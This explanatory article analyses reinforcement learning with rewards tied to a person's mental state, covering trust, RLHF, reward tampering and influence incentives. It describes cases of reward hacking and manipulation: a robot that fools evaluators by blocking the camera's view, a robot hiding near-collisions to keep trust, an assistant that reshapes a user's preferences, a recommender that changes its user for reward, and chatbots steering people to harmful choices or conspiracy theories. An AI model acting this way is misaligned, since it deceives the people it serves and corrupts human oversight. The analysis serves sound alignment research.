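# Rewards that depend on a person's mental state, and how an agent influences its own reward through the person

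## Rewards, hidden states and three ways a person enters the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and learns to maximize the total reward. For many tasks the reward measures something physical, such as the distance a robot has covered. For others it depends on a person, such as how satisfied a user is or how an evaluator rates a piece of work. The reward then depends partly on the person's mental state, meaning anything in them that affects how they judge the agent, such as trust, expectations, beliefs, preferences or mood. Since the agent's actions can change that mental state, the agent can increase its reward by doing the task better or by changing the person.

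A robot whose reward depends only on finishing the job keeps going at full speed even when the person working next to it has begun to lose trust in it, perhaps after a clumsy turn. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward with one part for progress on the task and another for the user's satisfaction, and the satisfaction part may increase with trust. A robot with this reward might slow down or explain its movements, losing some time to regain the user's trust. Most users would probably welcome that. But the satisfaction part would be just as high if the robot could get the same trust by hiding its near-collisions from the user. Tsoi and colleagues call this problem influential inseparability: an agent that can influence a person's mental state for the better must also be able to use the same mechanism for the worse.

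Influence here means changing how a person's mental state develops, compared with how it would have developed if the agent had done nothing. The term implies no blame, and it covers both slowing down to regain trust and hiding a near-collision.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of ending in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent may be unsure what its actions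 will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

Their small example is a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. The agent can go east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. An agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. Adding a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and ending the run there, makes the corridor a complete MDP. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The best policy here is to go east in cells 1 and 2 and west in cell 4.

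To compare policies in less obvious cases one needs a single number for a whole run. That number is the return, the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite even when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and for 0.84 if it takes 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

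The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. With a horizon of one step, an agent in cell 1 cannot reach the goal, so east and west are equally good. With two steps, going east twice brings it to the goal with probability 0.81. When there is no fixed end, the discount factor acts as a horizon, and an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ plans as if it had about 20 steps left. Both settings matter a lot for influence on people, because changing a person often lowers reward now and raises it later. The robot that slows down accepts less reward on the current step to get more on later ones. If the trust takes a step or more to recover, a robot with $\gamma = 0$ has no reason to slow down.

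The robot also cannot observe trust directly, as it can its own position. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by dropping the MDP's assumption that the agent sees the state and keeping the rest of the MDP. The agent instead receives an observation, and the model specifies the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

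Suppose that the three cells without the goal all look alike. The agent can then do no better than keep a probability for each cell. Kaelbling and colleagues call this distribution a belief state; "the agent's belief" will do here. Let it begin at one third for each of cells 1, 2 and 4. The agent goes east and does not see the goal. Its belief, in the order of the cells, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45. Cell 4 gains because an agent that started there has probably just bumped into the end wall. Cell 2 gains because an agent that started in cell 1 has probably arrived there, whereas one that started in cell 2 would most likely be at the goal by now and would have noticed. After another move east without the goal, the figures are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The rule behind them is Bayes' rule,

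$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ the new one and $O(s',a,o)$ the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to $s'$. The belief contains everything in the agent's past that bears on what to do next. Finding the exact optimal policy is another matter: Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable", and practical systems approximate it.

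For the robot and its user, levels of trust take the place of the cells. The task state, the part of the world outside the person's mind that the task concerns, may be fully observable, but the robot has to infer the mental state from facial expressions, posture and spoken replies alone. POMDPs also have no separate categories for actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. This suits a hidden mental state, because when the robot asks a user whether they feel comfortable, it learns something about their mood and may well change it.

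### Rewards fitted to people's judgements

So far the reward function has simply been given. For many tasks nobody knows how to write one down, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by fitting a reward function to people's judgements and then maximising it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network $\hat r$ to predict the answers, on the assumption that

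$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and each sum runs over the steps of a clip. If one clip's total is a single point higher than the other's, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being the one people prefer. Meanwhile the agent learned to maximise $\hat r$, and its new behaviour supplied new clips for people to compare.

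Most of the method's parts already existed. Karl Johan Åström described decision processes with imperfect information in 1965, the formula for comparisons follows a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and others had trained agents on human ratings. Christiano and colleagues added scale, with agents that learned Atari games and simulated robot movement from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. ChatGPT later made the method famous. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps for language models: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Lambert calls the signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". He now treats RLHF as one component of a longer training process, alongside reinforcement learning on problems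 with verifiable answers, where the reward need not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Quantity, instrument, standard

A mental state can play three different roles in a reward, and influencing the person means something different in each.

In the case of the wavering user, trust is a quantity to raise, as distance covered is for a racing robot, so influencing the user is part of the task as the designer wrote it. The risk is that the designer chooses the wrong quantity. Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the satisfaction part might reward high trust, accurate expectations or positive surprise, depending on the domain, and these can conflict. Hiding a near-collision, for example, raises the user's trust but makes their expectations less accurate. Positive surprise depends on exceeding the user's expectations, so a robot could earn it by doing excellent work or, more easily, by keeping those expectations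 low.

A rating is usually an *instrument* for finding out whether something else has happened, much as a thermometer is for finding out whether a room is warm. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects, with evaluators judging its behaviour from a camera image. The robot put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Nobody wanted the evaluators' approval for its own sake; their judgement was meant to show whether the robot had grasped the object. Influencing an instrument changes the reading without changing the outcome it is meant to measure.

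The fitting procedure gives little protection against this. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That is a reasonable model of lapses of attention, which affect good and bad clips alike. But if a particular movement produces the same error nearly every time, the network will learn the error as though it were a preference. More comparisons would not help much if the evaluators kept looking at the same misleading picture. OpenAI dealt with the case by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues to help evaluators judge it correctly.

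In the third role, a person's preferences are the *standard* by which they judge outcomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries leads to more satisfaction than continually urging good habits on her. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy routine, and she ends up satisfied. Her report of satisfaction is accurate, so there is no measurement error to correct, but the assistant has changed what she counts as a good result. The Alice who first asked for help might be horrified by the outcome she later endorses, and no fact comparable to whether the object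 is in the gripper settles which judgment is right. To describe such cases exactly, Carroll and colleagues developed the dynamic-reward MDP, a model in which the person's reward function can change.

Real cases mix the roles, and Alice's may be one of them. If the assistant soothed her by persuading her that fast food does her no harm, part of the change in her is a false belief, which makes her satisfaction a poor measure of her health. Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, so their notation represents both a deception and a change in preferences as a move from one $\theta$ to another. This is convenient for the mathematics, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to undo the harm, because evidence can correct a false belief, while a person whose preferences have changed need not have made any mistake.

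Social media are a more familiar mixed case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) repeats Stuart Russell's hypothesis, without claiming it is established, that recommendation algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more "likes". Even if this is true, what has gone wrong depends on why the company collects likes. If it wants to learn which content is useful, likes have become a less reliable measure. A company that wants cheerful users for their own sake may have got what it wanted, but if users' tastes have shifted along with their moods, the standard by which they judge content has changed too. The number of likes alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

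### The person's belief and the implemented reward

The word "belief" now has two meanings. The person's belief is part of their mental state, which is part of the world from the agent's side. For example, the evaluator who watched the grasping robot falsely believed that it was holding the object. The agent's belief is the probability distribution that an agent in a POMDP keeps over hidden states. This distribution can cover the person's belief too. For example, a robot might assign a probability of 0.8 to the user believing that it is holding the cup, whether or not it is. Bayes' rule fixes the agent's belief once the observations are in, so the agent cannot choose a more favorable one. But actions can change the person's belief, and a reward that depends on that belief gives the agent a reason to change it.

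An agent can influence a person without having any beliefs about them. Christiano and colleagues trained policies that map observations to actions, using a learning algorithm that reinforces whatever leads to more predicted reward. This procedure doesn't require a model of the evaluator. If a misplaced gripper happens to look right on camera and people prefer that clip, training reinforces the behavior that produced it.

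Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which rewards what the designer wants done, from the implemented one, which the system actually computes. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, and the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. A faulty implementation might reward rocks instead, and an agent that maximises the reward it receives will then collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues write the intended reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ and the one the agent observes as $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta$ stands for the settings of the reward function. For the grasping robot, the intended function rewards an object in the gripper, and the implemented function is a network trained on evaluators' judgements of the video. The robot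 widened the gap between the two functions by leading the evaluators to make a mistake. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward, so whether such a case counts depends partly on what one includes in that process.

When trust is the quantity being rewarded, the implemented reward can differ from the intended one before the robot has done anything. This happens if the designer wanted trust that the robot deserves but implemented a reward for trust of any kind. Alice's case fits the scheme less well. The intended settings $\Theta_*$ have no time index because Everitt and colleagues assume a single intended task for simplicity, but what Alice wants at the end differs from what she asked for at the start. Someone has to decide which of her preferences the intended reward should follow before anyone can judge how far her assistant's implemented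 reward departs from it.

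## The decision model with the person's mental state inside it

Tsoi and colleagues presented their model in a track for early-stage ideas at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. The model is a POMDP whose hidden part is the mental state of the person the agent works with. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had instead hidden the person's reward function, which the robot shares but has to learn. A person's trust is harder to learn, because the robot's behaviour changes it while the robot is estimating it.

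### State, cues and transitions

At each step the state is a pair, $s_t = (e_t, p_t)$. The agent fully observes the task state $e_t$, which includes positions in a shared workspace and progress on the job. The mental state $p_t$ covers trust, expectations of competence, surprise, comfort and overall satisfaction. The agent observes only cues to it, such as the user's words, expression and posture, and sometimes how passive they become in a shared task. The observation function, $Z(o \mid s', a)$, links these cues to the hidden state.

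The mental state must also include some information about the past. Tsoi and colleagues draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and add that people often prefer improving to declining performance even when the total output is the same. For example, one robot might deliver 2, 3 and 4 parts in successive hours while another delivers 4, 3 and 2. A user who expects each hour to match the last sees two gains from the first robot and two losses from the second. Since the reward in a Markov model can depend only on the present state, the user's current expectation must be a component of $p_t$. Each such component is one more thing the agent must infer from the same few cues.

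The transition function splits into two factors:

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = P(e' \mid e, a)\; P(p' \mid p, a, e, o)$$

The first factor describes the physical task, and the second, which Tsoi and colleagues call the human mental dynamics, describes how the person's mind responds. An example with invented numbers shows what the second factor does. Suppose the person's trust is either high or low, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to high trust. The robot can explain its movements, rush the job, or wait.

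| Action | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Predicted probability of high trust | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Rush | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0 |

The prediction for "explain" is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, and the other two follow in the same way.

The table includes waiting because Tsoi and colleagues count inaction as an action. A robot that stands idle can erode trust, and here waiting lowers the probability of high trust from 0.6 to 0.56. Influence is measured against doing nothing, so "explain" should be compared with 0.56 rather than 0.6. Relative to waiting, explaining raises the probability of high trust by 0.18 and rushing lowers it by 0.10. Waiting itself counts as no influence even though trust falls, which a user left waiting might dispute.

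The first factor of the split doesn't contain $p$, so in the model a user who loses trust and grabs the controls has no effect on the task, although Tsoi and colleagues say that changes in people's behaviour follow changes in their mental state. Trust therefore matters to the agent only through the reward. Adding $p$ to the first factor would give the agent a reason to maintain trust even if its reward depended on the task alone. The second factor contains $o$, but the transition function of a POMDP depends only on the state and the action. Storing the latest observation in the state would fix this. Because $p'$ depends on $e$ rather than $e'$, a person reacts to a collision one step after it happens, which matters little if the steps are short.

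After acting, the agent looks for cues and applies Bayes' rule. Say the robot has explained itself and the user nods. Users with high trust nod with probability 0.8 and users with low trust with probability 0.3, so the new probability of high trust is

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.592}{0.670} \approx 0.88.$$

Without a nod, the estimate would have been 0.45. A nod comes 67% of the time, and the weighted average of the two estimates is again 0.74. So if the robot's model is right, observing the user does not raise its estimate on average. The same nod after "rush" would have brought the estimate only to 0.69. The robot's estimate therefore depends heavily on how it assumes its own action affected the user.

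### Two scores and no exchange rate

The reward keeps its task and satisfaction parts as two separate components:

$$R(e,p,a) = \langle r_{task}(e,a),\; r_{sat}(e,p,a) \rangle.$$

The function itself stays fixed, and what the agent can change is one of its inputs. The return of a policy $\pi$ from the agent's belief $b$ has two components as well:

$$V^\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; b_0 = b, \pi\Big].$$

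When each policy is scored on two numbers, often no policy is highest on both. Suppose the satisfaction score is 1 for high trust and 0 for low, and each action is scored by the trust it leaves behind. Then "explain" scores (0.8, 0.74), "rush" scores (1.0, 0.46), and waiting scores (0, 0.56). The robot can discard waiting because it is worse than explaining on both numbers. "Rush" is better than "explain" on the first number and worse on the second, so the model doesn't rank them. Tsoi and colleagues say that one must choose from a set of possibly optimal policies by balancing efficiency against the long-term relationship, but they don't specify how to strike that balance.

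The usual way to close the gap is to add the scores with a weight $w$ on trust. Explaining then wins when

$$0.8 + 0.74w > 1.0 + 0.46w,$$

that is, when $w$ exceeds about 0.71. At a weight of 0.7 the robot rushes and at 0.72 it explains, with nothing about the user having changed. The figure also has no meaning apart from the scales of the two scores. If the designer scored trust from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the threshold would be 0.071. A designer could avoid weights by demanding, say, the fastest action that keeps the probability of high trust above 0.7, but then someone has to justify the 0.7.

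In the formula of Tsoi and colleagues, $r_{sat}$ depends on the mental state before the action changes it. Present trust is the same whichever action the robot takes, so if $r_{sat}$ depends on trust alone, any trust gained by explaining raises the reward only on the next step, after discounting. In a run of two steps, the threshold becomes $0.71/\gamma$, or about 0.75 for $\gamma = 0.95$. With $\gamma = 0$, no weight would be large enough.

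### From driving badly to looking good

All of this assumes that an agent's actions move the mental state in a predictable way. Tsoi and colleagues tested this assumption with students who took turns driving and watching Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Drivers were told to steer it by remote control past fixed and moving obstacles to a set goal, in either a "competent" or an "incompetent" manner, while keeping it safe. The instructions did not define the two words, and the observers did not know which instruction the driver had received. Instructed competence had a correlation of 0.69 with the competence observers perceived and 0.78 with the drivers' own ratings (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in order).

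The observers' figure is the informative one, since the drivers knew what they had been told to do. It shows that people can tell deliberately good driving from deliberately bad driving, which is a minimal requirement. Humans chose every movement in the pilot. No agent optimised anything, and no program estimated the observers' mental state or acted on the estimate. The correlation also does not show how one person's perception changes from a given starting point, which is what $P(p' \mid p, a, e, o)$ describes. Most importantly, the pilot did not try to separate competent driving from the appearance of competence, and the difficulty with rewarding a mental state arises when the two differ.

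Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, used a program to search for robot motion that people would rate highly. Their data came from 60 people who followed a simulated robot through a virtual warehouse and gave 2,964 ratings. A causal Bayesian network (a graph of which variables affect which, with probabilities attached) used eight seconds of the robot's movement to predict whether the follower would rate the robot as competent. It was right about 84% of the time for people it had not been trained on. When it predicted a low rating, a search changed the robot's movement in small steps until the predicted probability of a high rating passed 0.9. The search skipped combinations that were rare in the data, to avoid flukes.

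Diehl and colleagues then showed videos of the original and altered movements to 40 people, who judged how competent the follower would find the robot. The average rating rose from 1.96 for the original movements to 3.59 for the altered ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. A second group of 40 saw scenes in which the network had been wrong, because the follower had in fact rated the robot highly. Their average rose from 2.69 to 3.42. These viewers gave the original movements a low rating even though the follower had approved of them. Diehl and colleagues take this as a sign that the network finds further cases in need of correction. It could equally mean that people looking down at a map see something different from a person walking behind the robot. The follower's recorded movements also stayed the same in the altered videos, so viewers had to guess the follower's opinion of robot movements that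 the follower had never followed.

In most scenes the search made the robot head more directly for its goal, which probably improved its navigation as well as how good it looked. In one of the 20 scenes the search turned the robot towards a wall. Diehl and colleagues had left walls and pedestrians out of the network to keep it simple enough for the amount of data they had.

### The estimate is what gets optimised

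No robot can maximise satisfaction itself, because satisfaction is hidden. What it can maximise is the average over its own belief,

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues noted that this looks odd, because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answered that the belief comes from a correct model of how the world changes and what the agent observes, so the reward averaged over the belief equals the true expected reward. Assuming a correct model is reasonable for a robot in a corridor of four cells, but much harder to justify when the model describes how a stranger's trust responds to an explanation.

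An error in the robot's model can raise its estimate of trust without changing the trust itself. Suppose the explanation ends with a friendly chime, and 80% of users nod at the chime whatever they think of the robot. The nod now carries no information, so the true probability of high trust stays at 0.74. But the robot still assumes that distrustful users nod only 30% of the time, so its estimate moves to 0.88 after a nod and 0.45 otherwise, averaging 0.80. A robot that plans with this faulty model won't foresee the increase, because under the model the average is still 0.74. A robot that learns by trial and error, with rewards based on its own estimates, would receive more reward for chiming. Training would then reinforce the chime, even if the robot never worked out that it was faking a cue.

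Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, used an estimate of this kind to control a real robot. They took the network of Diehl and colleagues, removed the variables for the person's position and for how clear the robot's intentions seemed, and ran it on a wheeled service robot in the corridors around their laboratory. The robot used its own motion, and no cues from people, to predict how competent it would look. Whenever the prediction fell below 0.5, it searched for a nearby alternative and drove that way for a second before checking again.

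| Average over 10 runs each | Straight | Corner | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted competence, ordinary navigation | 93% | 25% | 74% |
| Predicted competence, with the network | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Path efficiency, ordinary navigation | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.869 |
| Path efficiency, with the network | 0.979 | 0.876 | 0.966 |

The rise in predicted competence at corners is weak evidence of a real improvement, because the same network chose the movements and scored them, but other measures do support one. The share of time steps in which the robot got closer to its goal rose from 0.72 to 0.94, and it stopped far less often, although its path became less direct. The interventions made things slightly worse on straight runs. Liang and colleagues also saw the robot drive close to walls and sometimes towards them, and they propose a filter that would switch the network off in tight spaces.

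The researchers had checked the network beforehand against human labels and found high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is agreement by chance, 1 is perfect). However, the labels covered 57 stretches of ordinary navigation. Such a test shows that the estimate is accurate for the robot's existing behaviour, but the robot leaves that range once a search starts picking movements because they score well on the estimate. The walls are a fairly harmless example, since anyone can see a robot heading for a wall, but an error in an estimate of trust would be much harder to spot.

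### Is good influence separable from bad?

The example seems to bear out the claim of influential inseparability, since the transition probabilities that let the robot raise trust to 0.74 also let it lower trust to 0.46. But a reward for trust gives the robot little reason to lower it. A more worrying possibility is a fourth action, "rush and conceal", in which the robot hurries and hides its near-collisions from the user. If concealing has the same effect on trust as explaining, this action earns (1.0, 0.74). It matches or beats the other actions on both scores, so no positive weight on trust would make the robot prefer an honest explanation.

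But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that this action is available. A robot that could only explain or wait could raise trust to 0.74 and do no worse than 0.56. The satisfaction score can also depend on $e$ and $a$, so a designer who anticipated concealment could give no credit for trust won that way. The claim is therefore too strong as a general law. It is more plausible for agents with a very wide range of actions, especially those that talk.

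Tsoi and colleagues support it with a trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with either a neutral chatbot that tried to serve their interests or a manipulative one with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, such as handling a conflict, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one. Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of established psychological tactics did not make it more effective (41.5%). In the same scenarios, 86.4% of those who used the manipulative chatbot without the list found it helpful, against 87.1% for the neutral one, so a reward based on this measure of satisfaction would barely differ between the two.

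Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using the same system to argue in both directions on the same kind of belief. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Users' opinions were again a poor guide. In the first experiment, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, but across all four experiments, in conversations where the chatbot did as instructed, they tended to rate the debunking chatbot's arguments as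 stronger.

So far this supports Tsoi and colleagues. But when Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its misleading effect fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its corrective effect stayed about the same, at 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot never argued for the theory, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. Some of the misleading effect remained because the chatbot could still choose suggestive true statements and leave out the context. GPT-5.2, one of four newer models in the last experiment, mostly would not promote the theories even when allowed to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

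In the decision model, the instruction to be truthful removes some of the agent's possible actions, which are more useful for bad influence than for good. The agent keeps the underlying ability, and anyone who controls its instructions can leave out the one about truthfulness. Inseparability therefore seems roughly right about what a general-purpose chatbot can do, but wrong about what a particular deployed agent must be able to do. Neither trial shows that a reward for satisfaction would lead an agent to manipulate people, because in both trials the researchers told the chatbot to manipulate them.

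Tsoi and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of the model is the greater risk, because designers can hardly limit how fast an agent changes a person's trust if the model doesn't include trust. This is a good reason to put $p$ in the state, but whether to reward the agent for $p$ is a separate decision. With a weight of zero on trust, the robot in the example predicts that rushing will cut the probability of high trust to 0.46, but still rushes. If the designer forbids any action predicted to take that probability below 0.5, the robot explains instead, even though its reward doesn't depend on trust. A robot that could rush and conceal would do so, because concealment satisfies the rule as well as honesty does and takes no extra time.

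## Why changing the person can become the best policy

An agent that plans ahead values an action both for the reward it brings now and for the situation it leads to. The Bellman equation expresses this as a formula. For the composite state of task and person, with the task and satisfaction scores added into one reward $R$ at a fixed weight, it reads

$$V(e,p) = \max_a \Big[ R(e,p,a) + \gamma \sum_{e',p'} P(e' \mid e,a)\, P(p' \mid p,a,e)\, V(e',p') \Big].$$

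Here $V(e,p)$ is the highest expected return the agent can get from task state $e$ and mental state $p$. The expression in brackets is the value of taking action $a$, usually written $Q(e,p,a)$, and the best policy always takes an action with the highest $Q$. The equation is simplest when the agent can see $p$. When it can't, the agent's belief about the state replaces the state, and the reasoning is the same.

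### Three parts of an action's value

To see where an action's value comes from, compare it with waiting. Write $W(x,y)$ for the expected value of the next state if the task develops as it would after action $x$ and the person as they would after action $y$. For an action $a$ and the waiting action $a_0$,

$$Q(a)-Q(a_0) = \underbrace{R(a)-R(a_0)}_{\text{immediate reward}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,[W(a,a_0)-W(a_0,a_0)]}_{\text{through the task}} + \underbrace{\gamma\,[W(a,a)-W(a,a_0)]}_{\text{through the person}}.$$

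The split is exact because $W(a,a_0)$ appears once with each sign and so cancels. Changing the person first and the task second could move some value from one part to the other, but the total would stay the same.

In this example, the robot can explain its movements, rush or wait at each of two steps, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a weight of 1 on trust. We also assume that rushing leaves a part in the wrong place, and that fixing it reduces the reward on the next step by 0.1.

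| Compared with waiting | Immediate reward | Through the task | Through the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.8 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.971 |
| Rush | 1.0 | −0.095 | −0.095 | 0.810 |

The robot explains itself because that gives the larger total reward. Rushing loses the same amount of reward through the misplaced part as through the lost trust, and the robot has equal reason to avoid each loss because it maximises only the total. A designer who wants the agent to ignore what it gains through the person therefore has to change the objective or restrict the agent's actions.

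So the agent doesn't need to intend to influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the way a user's preferences change is another part of the environment that a system must account for, at least implicitly, to get a high reward. Many learning algorithms keep one estimate of $Q$ for each action in each state and adjust it towards the returns that follow, without ever computing the three parts.

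### A recommender that gains by changing its user

In a constructed example of how this can go wrong, a recommender shows a person one item per step, either ordinary or provocative. Its reward is the score the person gives that item at that moment. A single provocative item permanently changes the person.

| | Ordinary item | Provocative item |
|---|---|---|
| Person before the change | 1 | −3 |
| Person after the change | 0 | 2 |

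Over $H$ steps without discounting, ordinary items earn $H$. Provocative items earn −3 on the first step and 2 on each of the others, which makes

$$-3 + 2(H-1) = 2H - 5.$$

The two policies tie at $H = 5$, with 5 points each. At $H = 6$ the provocative items earn 7 points and the other policy earns 6, and at $H = 20$ the totals are 35 and 20. Changing the person loses 4 points on the first step, where the reward is −3 instead of 1, and gains 1 point on every later step. If changing the person is worthwhile at all, it is best to do it immediately, because each step of delay gives up one of those extra points.

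When the interaction has no fixed end, the same comparison uses the discount factor. Changing the person pays when

$$-3 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which simplifies to $\gamma > 0.8$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, provocative items are worth 15 in total and ordinary ones 10. A learning algorithm that has found the best policy would store two numbers for the unchanged person, 15 for showing a provocative item now and 14.5 for an ordinary one. (The ordinary item is worth 14.5 rather than 10 because the recommender can still change the person on the next step.) The difference of 0.5 consists of −4 in immediate reward and +4.5 through the person, but the algorithm stores neither of those figures.

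As with Alice and her assistant, the person's scores are accurate. The person as they were at the start would have given six provocative items −18 points in total, but the recommender's reward doesn't include that judgement.

The example assumes that the person stays after the first unpleasant item. If they might leave for good, after which the recommender gets no further reward, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ a 28% risk of leaving is enough to make the provocative item a bad choice. Being able to leave therefore gives users some protection, but it is weak where leaving is difficult or the change is pleasant from the start.

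### Influence and influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues give definitions that apply to any such case. They assume an inaction policy, $\pi_{noop}$, that always does nothing. The natural evolution of the person's mental state is the probability distribution over its possible courses under this policy. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

$$P(p_0, p_1, \dots, p_H \mid \pi) \neq P(p_0, p_1, \dots, p_H \mid \pi_{noop}).$$

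The paper's formula stops one step earlier, so it would miss a change caused by the last action. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

In the recommender example, suppose showing ordinary items counts as inaction. At $H = 5$ there is no influence incentive, because one of the two optimal policies leaves the person alone. From $H = 6$ onwards there is an influence incentive. Preventing a change can also be influence. If the person would have come to like provocative items anyway, say through friends, a recommender that kept their taste the same would be influencing them.

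The definition also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. A recommender with this objective would choose at random between ordinary and provocative items, so it would probably change the person within a few steps. By the definition it has an influence incentive, even though its reward doesn't depend on the person and it therefore gains nothing from the change. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "incentive", and definitions based on causal diagrams would exclude the case. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally less harmful than intentional influence. Their definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to people than for explaining why it happens.

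The definition also describes optimal policies, so an influence incentive indicates what kind of policy successful training would produce. A particular trained system may be far from optimal and may never find such a policy.

### When influence must pay

The recommender's result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for what they call 2-reward models, a simple type of dynamic-reward MDP with finitely many states, no chance events, and only two possible mental states for the person. The person starts in one mental state, moves to the other only if the agent takes a certain action in a certain reachable state, and can't move back. The objective is the real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's mental state at that step.

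The condition concerns average reward per step over an endless run. Let $\bar r_{changed}$ be the average that some policy achieves after the change, and $\bar r_{unchanged}$ the best average available without ever making it. If

$$\bar r_{changed} - \bar r_{unchanged} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, then the real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

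The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, changes the person, and then follows the better policy. However much reward these first steps lose, their number is fixed, so their effect on the average shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The influencing policy therefore keeps its higher average. Over a long enough run of $h$ steps, its total reward exceeds that of any policy that leaves the person alone by more than $\varepsilon h$, so none of those policies can be optimal.

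For the recommender, the averages are 2 and 1, and the lead in total reward is $H - 5$. If a designer tried to prevent the change by raising the penalty for the first provocative item from 3 points to 300, the lead would become $H - 302$, and changing the person would yield more total reward from step 303. A one-time penalty only postpones the point at which influence yields more reward, although that may be enough for a system that never plans that far ahead.

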